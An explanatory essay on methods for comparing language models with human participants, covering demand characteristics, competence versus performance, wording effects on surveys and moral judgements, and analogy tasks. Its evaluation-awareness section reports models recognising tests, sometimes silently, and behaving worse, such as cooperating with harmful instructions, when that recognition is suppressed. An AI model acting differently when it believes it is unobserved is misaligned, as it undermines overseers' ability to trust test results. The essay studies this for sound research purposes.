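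Orne concluded that participants try to be good subjects, which includes helping the experiment succeed. The cues that convey the hypothesis to them, called demand characteristics, include rumours, instructions and the procedure itself. If the same test comes before and after a treatment, any student can tell that the experimenter expects a change. In one of Orne's studies, the predicted effect appeared only in participants who could state the hypothesis. He suspected that subtle cues have the strongest influence, because participants who are fully aware of what the experimenter wants may shift their responses the other way in an effort to be honest.

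A prompt that hints at the hypothesis can also make a model more likely to give the predicted answer, whether or not the model has anything like a wish to please. This can happen because post-training rewards replies that people like, and because training text often describes an experiment and then its expected result. Running each condition in a new conversation removes one of Orne's cues, the contrast between conditions.

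### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real use. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at telling tests from ordinary use.

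The results depended heavily on the question. On two sets of tasks, one in coding and one in other professional work, GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but over 89% of the same transcripts when asked about its origin. Asking the question may also prime the model to suspect a test. This would not affect AUROC if it raised the scores of both kinds of transcript equally, but the researchers acknowledge that it may not.

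A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so otherwise, though some models mention being tested without being asked. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did it significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises interpreting the model's good results on alignment tests alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

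A model's written output is an incomplete measure of whether it is aware of being tested. According to Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested for alignment in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of being tested or might only show it less. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was sometimes aware of being tested without saying so.

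In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for evaluation awareness in the activations of six open models. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that contrasted a real user with an AI evaluator. At the best layer, this direction distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the benchmark showed no sign of awareness. In the Olmo models, which have published versions from several training stages, the distinction was present in the base model and became clearer after the first stage of post-training.

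It is less certain that the direction represents being tested. Benchmark questions and ordinary conversations also differ in topic and style, and the direction hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The best evidence for this interpretation is that steering the activations towards the "evaluator" side made models mention being tested more often.

There is also some evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. Anthropic, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested made some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, modestly more common, but had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic also suggests another explanation, that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real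 use.

These findings come from safety tests, where the approved answer is often obvious. Recognising that a question about 49 and 51 is part of an experiment isn't enough to identify which answer would support the hypothesis. Guessing the hypothesis is closer to what Orne studied. In the nearest example, cited in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the precise purpose of alignment tests.

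If all the conditions look equally like a test, much of the effect of recognising the test should cancel out when the researcher compares them. That effect is more likely to distort the comparison when one condition looks stranger than another. For example, in an odd scene where a cup falls and a cat jumps, replacing the cat with a rubber ball removes the animal but may also make the scene look more or less like a test.

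Orne recommended asking participants after an experiment what they thought its purpose was, but warned that both sides have reasons to avoid an honest answer. Experimenters do not want to lose data, and participants know they are not supposed to have guessed. A researcher can ask a model this question in a separate conversation for each condition, so that asking cannot affect the answers under study. If the model can identify the hypothesis from one condition's prompts but not from the other's, the researcher should match the conditions better.

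### Matching instructions and practice

Psycholinguists distinguish competence (what a system knows or can do) from performance (what it does on a particular occasion). Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons of people and machines should respect this distinction, as comparisons of adults, infants and animals already do. Infants drop their toys as if they did not know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to know about falling but lack the motor control to show it.

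Comparisons between people and language models can mislead when the two are tested under different conditions. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues tested both on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", and people did better on the difficult ones. In 2023 Lampinen pointed out that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Millière and Rathkopf recount that Lampinen gave language models prompts with a few worked examples to make up for this. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

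The earlier gap was therefore poor evidence that models cannot handle nested grammar. The examples could have helped the models by clarifying the task or by teaching them the pattern, as practice could have done for people. A researcher could test this by comparing nested examples with examples that use the same format but simple sentences. If both help equally, the nested examples probably only clarified the task.

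Matching the conditions exactly is rarely possible:

| What people receive | Nearest equivalent for a model | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with feedback | Worked examples in the prompt | The model can draw on the exact examples throughout |
| Comprehension questions | The same questions before the task | The questions and answers stay in the context |
| Time to think | Space to reason in writing | Seconds and words of reasoning are not comparable |

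Wang and colleagues found that nearly all the published economic experiments they reviewed left out examples and comprehension questions when they tested models. Space to reason also affects how well a model performs. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars "because the ____ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The model was able to solve the problem but answered wrongly when it had too little processing.

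Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or choose different materials for each. An example of the second involves image classifiers that confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The classifiers could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from the same kind of list, they agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. A language model's strange answer to a forced choice may likewise come from the options rather than from an unusual way of organising concepts.

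The third approach helped test a claim about how people and machines recognise objects. People could identify an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy dropped sharply once the piece shrank below a critical size. Machines' accuracy declined gradually, which suggested a fundamental difference. But the researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. When others chose pieces to suit the machines, the machines' accuracy dropped sharply too. Prompts that psychologists have refined for human readers may have the same bias.

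A difference between subjects can remain even when the test conditions are fair. Chimpanzees cannot produce English speech sounds, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because signing removed the obstacle of speech, his failure was better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn grammar than a failure to speak English would have been.

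### Studying models like animals

Research on animals may be a better guide than research on people, since it deals with subjects whose abilities and limits are unfamiliar. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, argue that it guards against crediting a system with too much ability or too little. People made the first error in the early 1900s with a horse called Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his owner's unconscious cues.

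The other error is to credit a system with too little ability. Dogs did badly in a test where researchers moved a treat behind a screen in a container and brought the container back empty. Researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects, but later work showed that the dogs had been following the container. Other tests suggested that dogs can keep track of hidden objects. Voudouris and colleagues compare this with language models' trouble with sums such as "100100100+999999". The way a model splits long numbers into tokens can cause errors even if the model can add, and models do much better when researchers reduce this problem.

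Researchers can also judge machines too harshly by measuring them against an inflated picture of human ability, a mistake in judging nonhumans that Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. A related mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss an ability because the system achieves it differently from people. A model that adds by a general method no person uses can still add, and in a study of representational structure that method would be the finding.

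Lin makes a stronger case against applying human concepts to models without retesting them, arguing that similar answers do not imply similar mechanisms and that a language model has no opinions or intentions to report. Researchers can accept the first point without settling the second, because a representation only has to carry information that the model uses.

Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025), in *The Ethics Engine*, are more optimistic about using human questionnaires on models. They compare prompt sensitivity in models to demand characteristics in human studies, which psychologists handle by asking about the same trait in many ways. But averaging many answers only makes a score more reliable, and does not show that it is valid. Researchers have linked people's authoritarianism scores to other attitudes and behaviour, but those links may not hold for models, so a model's score would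 need its own evidence of this kind.

Comparing language models with animals also has limits, because animals have not read about the experiments and share an evolutionary history with people that language models lack. Researchers have to test animals without words, but language models learn mainly from text. *CheeseBench* (2026) tests models on tasks from published rodent experiments, with only a numerical reward as feedback and no task-specific instructions. This is closer to the original experimental conditions, but the model must work out the task from rewards alone. If a model fails, a researcher should give it the same task with written instructions before concluding that it lacks the ability under study.

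## The same changes of wording given to people and to models

A rewording that changes a model's answers might change people's answers too. Researchers have to test both with the same changes to find out whether models are more sensitive to wording than people, or just sensitive to different changes. Few experiments do this, and some of the best known take their human results from older literature.

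When people and models respond differently, there are three main explanations, and further tests can help to separate them:

| Explanation | How the model behaves | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable structure | Its answers change between wordings with the same meaning | The changes persist under several answer formats |
| A different but stable structure | Its answers are consistent but follow other distinctions than people's | The same pattern recurs with new wordings and items |
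| An artefact of the test | Its answers depend on labels, positions or other demands of the test | The difference shrinks when the researcher removes the demand |

### Survey questions

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend on how a question is asked. For instance, people tend to agree with statements, and more people will say no to allowing something than yes to forbidding it. *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models for five such biases. The models were three sizes of Llama 2, the chat version of each, Solar (another post-trained version of the largest Llama 2), and two versions of GPT-3.5.

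The researchers altered questions from a panel of Americans run by the Pew Research Center, sampled 50 answers to each version, and measured how often the relevant options were chosen. They also introduced typing errors, which people usually read through without trouble. Here are the changes for four of the models, in percentage points. In the first five rows, a positive number is a change in the same direction as people's:

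| Change to the question | Llama 2 70B | Solar | Llama 2 70B chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading question ("Wouldn't you agree...?") | +7.3 | +18.5 | +11.1 | +5.5 |
| Options in reverse order | +5.1 | +9.7 | −0.5* | −2.7* |
| Middle option added or removed | +12.2 | +17.5 | +26.5 | +25.0 |
| "Don't know" added | +2.4 | +1.9 | +1.6 | −11.9 |
| "Forbid" instead of "allow" | −42.2 | +6.8* | +4.0* | +25.3 |
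| Inner letters of each word scrambled | −3.1* | +2.6* | −5.3* | −28.7 |

An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant. The first and last rows use the same original questions, so they can be compared directly. Scrambling the letters moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers about five times as far as the leading question did. None of the nine models showed all five human biases, and every one responded significantly to at least one kind of typing error. The chat versions of Llama 2 responded less to most changes of wording than the base models did, but their responses to typing errors were 68% larger on average.

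Some of these figures are probably artifacts of the test. For "forbid" and "allow", the score is the share of answers B ("no") to the original question minus the share of answers A ("yes") to the altered one, so a model that always chose A would score −100. The three base versions of Llama 2 scored between −42 and −60, with the most extreme scores on the questions where they were most certain. A habit of choosing A would produce this pattern, whereas people with firm opinions are less affected by wording. The base models also seldom gave an option letter. The researchers sampled single tokens until they had 50 valid answers, and only about 2% of the tokens from Llama 2 70B were valid.

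The effect of scrambling words is harder to interpret. Scrambled words break into unfamiliar tokens, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers may reflect misread questions rather than a change in the opinions it expresses. Having the model restore the spelling before answering would help distinguish the two.

The human half of the comparison is also weak, because Tjuatja and colleagues tested no people. They compare the direction of each effect with earlier findings and acknowledge that they cannot compare its size. Their evidence on typing errors comes from research on reading, and people who can read a scrambled question might still answer it differently. They also describe how Webson and Pavlick found in 2022 that models did surprisingly well with irrelevant or misleading instructions, and assumed that people would not. Webson and Pavlick later tested people and found that this assumption was wrong.

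The same limitation applies to *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025). They gave 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to nine models ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered every version of each question 25 times. All nine were more likely to choose an answer when it came last than when it came first. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving an answer from first to last raised its frequency by over 2,000%, so the model must rarely have chosen it when it came first.

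Rupprecht and colleagues call the models' preference for the last option human-like, but their human evidence also comes from earlier literature. People tend to favour late options when an interviewer reads them aloud and early ones when they read the list themselves. The researchers had expected the models to favour early options, since the questions were written. The models therefore resemble people who hear the options read aloud, and their preference is more likely to reflect a habit of answering than how they represent family or democracy.

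The researchers also measured robustness, counting a question as fully robust if the 25 answers to the altered version had exactly the same distribution as the 25 answers to the original. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often met this standard on more than half of the questions, while Llama 3.2 1B met it on fewer than 5% on average. But a model can fail this test by chance. If it gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two sets of 25 answers to the same prompt will match exactly only about 19% of the time. Smaller models also varied more when the prompt stayed the same, so their low scores don't show how much of the change was due to wording.

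### Small edits to moral scenarios

Survey experiments mostly test whether models change their answers when they should not. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail to change their answers when they should, using edits that change only a few letters or words but alter the meaning. One edit changed "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" to "to shave him". They aimed to show that models cannot replace human participants, but the results also bear on what distinctions the models make.

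The experiment used 30 scenarios from earlier psychological studies. A final sample of 374 Americans rated either the original scenarios or reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times. One of the models was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on about 10 million human answers from 160 psychology experiments.

| Subject | Average change in rating | Correlation between original and reworded ratings | Correlation with people on reworded scenarios |
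|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

People's average rating for cutting the elder's beard rose from −2.94 to 0.48 when the purpose was to shave him, while GPT-4o mini's hardly changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. When a campaign to release "wrongfully convicted prisoners" became one for "rightfully convicted prisoners", people's rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, but GPT-4o mini rated both campaigns about 3.8. GPT-4o mini did respond to some edits. When traps for stray cats became traps for rats, its rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59, although people's rose further, from −2.78 to 1.24.

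On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more. Correlations this high were easy to reach, because people rated 14 of the acts as clearly bad and the other 16 as clearly good. Judging from the published averages, a rater who gave all the bad acts one score and all the good acts another would correlate with people at 0.99, so the original scenarios can't show whether a model makes finer moral distinctions. On the reworded scenarios, GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated with people's about as well as people's ratings of the original scenarios did (0.54), as would be expected if the edits had not affected the model's ratings.

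An unstable structure explains these results poorly, because the models changed their ratings too little. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar text rather than similar meaning. If so, the models have a stable structure that differs from people's, in which an act is good or bad largely because of the words that usually describe it. This explanation fits GPT-4o mini best. Llama and Centaur changed their ratings about half as much as people did, and their correlations between original and reworded ratings did not differ significantly from people's after correction for multiple tests. In a separate analysis, though, their ratings followed a different pattern from people's.

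But the test may have failed to detect distinctions that the models make. The researchers gave the models, but not the people, example scenarios with ratings, and these may have led the models to follow a familiar pattern. A model might also treat "shave" as a misspelling of "shame", even though the instructions said that surprising words were not errors. A simple control would be to ask the model, in a separate conversation, why Person X cut the beard. If it answers that the elder wanted a shave but still rates the act at −3.8, it can interpret the edit correctly but did not use it in the rating.

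Average human ratings also hide disagreement. People's ratings of the campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.93 on a scale of only −4 to +4. No single model could match a group this divided, so the distance between a model and the average person partly reflects differences among people.

### Reversing a yes-or-no question

Someone who approves of a course of action should answer yes to "Do you approve?" and no to "Do you oppose?" In 2025 Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported that language models often fail to do this in moral dilemmas. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports that the models in their study gave the same answer to both questions far more often than people did, and did so consistently when the researchers repeated the questions.

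The bias persists across repeated runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the reversal alone doesn't show what the model is responding to. In a yes-or-no question, the model could be responding to the word "yes" itself, its position in the list of options, or the fact that it affirms what the question asks.

Huang separated them with 20 dilemmas, mostly taken word for word from earlier research, and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In each dilemma one course follows a moral rule and the other breaks it for the greater good. Let p(yes) be the probability that the model endorses breaking the rule when it has to say "yes" to do so, and p(no) the probability when it has to say "no". Then

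stance = p(yes) + p(no) − 1,

pull towards "yes" = p(yes) − p(no).

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 80% of the time. Its stance is 0.1, which is almost neutral, and its pull is −0.5, a strong tendency to answer "no". The first question alone would have suggested clear disapproval, and the second clear approval.

Printing the options in both orders then separates a preference for a word from a preference for a position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 came from a preference for "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. Nearly all of its apparent moral inconsistency was therefore a response to the format, much like the reversals Oh and Demberg produced by relabelling the options.

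GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning tended to choose the option that affirmed the question, but the bias barely showed when the options were "yes" and "no", where the pull was only −0.08. The pull was 0.42 when Huang replaced the words with the letters A and B and balanced the letters' meaning and order. Other pairs of labels also revealed the bias. In the yes-or-no format, a tendency to avoid the word "yes" may have cancelled it out. Testing only the reversed question would therefore have made Luna look like one of the most consistent models.

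How far any of these preferences changes an answer depends on how close the model is to indifference. Huang describes the relation with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(stance ± m)/s)),

where m is the strength of the pull, s is how gradually the answers change with the stance, and the stance comes from separate ratings. If m and s are both 0.3, a model with a stance of 0 endorses breaking the rule 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. With a stance of 0.9, the figures are 98% and 88%. The same pull therefore produces a gap of 46 points in one dilemma and 10 in another. A comparison of people and models can mislead for this reason, because whichever group is closer to indifference on the chosen dilemmas will look more sensitive to wording.

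To see whether the models had stable judgements apart from the answer format, Huang had them state their decisions in their own words. Other models classified the responses, and two judges from different model families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of them. These decisions agreed well with the models' ratings of the two courses on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87), and the ratings varied little across 24 ways of asking. Most of the instability therefore comes from the test, although Luna's preference for affirming the question may extend beyond it.

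Reasoning before answering reduced some of the effects but did not reliably remove them. It brought Sonnet 4.5's pull 0.70 closer to zero, and more reasoning reduced Luna's preference for affirming from 0.42 to 0.22. Huang's experiments extend Cheung and colleagues' result for models, but not their comparison with people, to models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The experiment did not test people on the versions with balanced letters, so it is unknown whether they would show a preference like Luna's. The survey and rewording experiments used models released by 2025, and their results may not hold for newer ones.

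### Analogies in unfamiliar alphabets

If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", most people will change "i j k l" to "i j k m". In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on many such problems. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that the model was drawing on familiar text, and altered the problems by shuffling the alphabet and increasing the steps between letters. They also tested people, mainly to check that the new problems were valid.

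Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the most extensive comparison. For the letter problems, they moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet with each problem. They also gave people and models altered versions of two other tasks, filling in a missing entry in a grid of digits and choosing which of two stories was more analogous to a third. The three experiments had 263, 301 and 245 human participants.

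| Task | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter problems, average over all alphabets | 75% | 35% | 45% |
| Digit grids, original | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| Digit grids, missing entry in a random place | 77% | 48% | 48% |
| Digit grids, symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% | 79% |
| Stories, correct answer first | 78% | | 100% |
| Stories, correct answer second | 78% | | 72% |
| Stories, correct answer paraphrased | 70% | | 72% |

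On the simplest letter problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell, especially with symbols. On harder problems, such as those that also reversed the sequence or doubled its letters, the difference between people and models across alphabets was smaller. People did badly on these too, solving only 36% of problems with one such complication, while GPT-4 solved 27%.

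In the digit grids, replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference, but moving the missing entry lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 33 percentage points. This is evidence against the idea that models simply fail on unfamiliar material. The missing entry in the original grids is always at the end, where a model that continues text would write it. When the gap is elsewhere, the model has to use later entries to fill an earlier one. GPT-4 could identify the position of the gap in all nine test cases, so misreading the format does not fully explain the drop. It may have had a method for continuing a pattern but not for finding the rule behind it.

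The evidence from the stories is weaker because there were only 18. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct answer came first and 13 when it came second. If order made no difference, the five changed answers would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time. But the difference was similar in the original study's data, with 16 and 11 correct. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%, and Lewis and Mitchell could not tell whether the model was really more sensitive to it than people were.

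### The dispute over counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that the shuffled alphabets tested counting rather than analogy. They reasoned that a model has to count letters' positions to find the letter two places after another, and that language models count badly. They gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code, and tested it on problems from Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 used code to find the letters' positions without being told to. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of 196 people, whereas GPT-4 without code did much worse. With code, GPT-4 did equally well on a new alphabet that could not have been in its training data.

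The errors also support their explanation. On ten problems, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. It used code to measure the gap in only one of them, and that was the only one it got right.

But the two versions differed in more than the ability to count. The version without code had to give only its answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first. Testing a version that could reason in writing but not run code would show which difference mattered.

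Lewis and Mitchell also reject the premise, arguing that solving the problems requires knowing only which letter comes next in the given alphabet, not each letter's numerical position. GPT-4 could name the next or previous letter in the shuffled alphabets at least 97% of the time. This result weakens the counting explanation for problems that move one step but does not refute it, because finding one neighbour is easier than finding several while also working out the rule.

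Scoring is also complicated because these problems have no single correct answer. Suppose "b f g h i" changes to "e f g h i". The intended rule is to repair the alphabetical sequence, but replacing the first letter with "e" fits just as well. Webb and colleagues found that 46% of the errors GPT-4 made when using code followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found in people. According to Webb and colleagues' published error counts, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 problems but none of the 20 that required repairing a sequence. In 16 of those 20, its answer followed another valid rule. Difficulty with counting cannot explain those 16 errors. They are better evidence that GPT-4 preferred a more literal rule than that it failed to find a rule.

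An artefact of the test explains part of the difference between people and models on the letter problems, but how much is unclear. The reply appeared before the experiments with digit grids and does not address them, and counting is a poor explanation for the effect of moving the gap in a grid. That effect is some of the best evidence here that models use a different procedure from people, because people did slightly better on the same grids when the gap moved.

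All these analogy experiments used models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason. The leading models of 2026 usually reason before they answer and can often run code, so a new experiment should test them with and without code. It should also change the position of the gap in the digit grids, because better counting alone should not help there.
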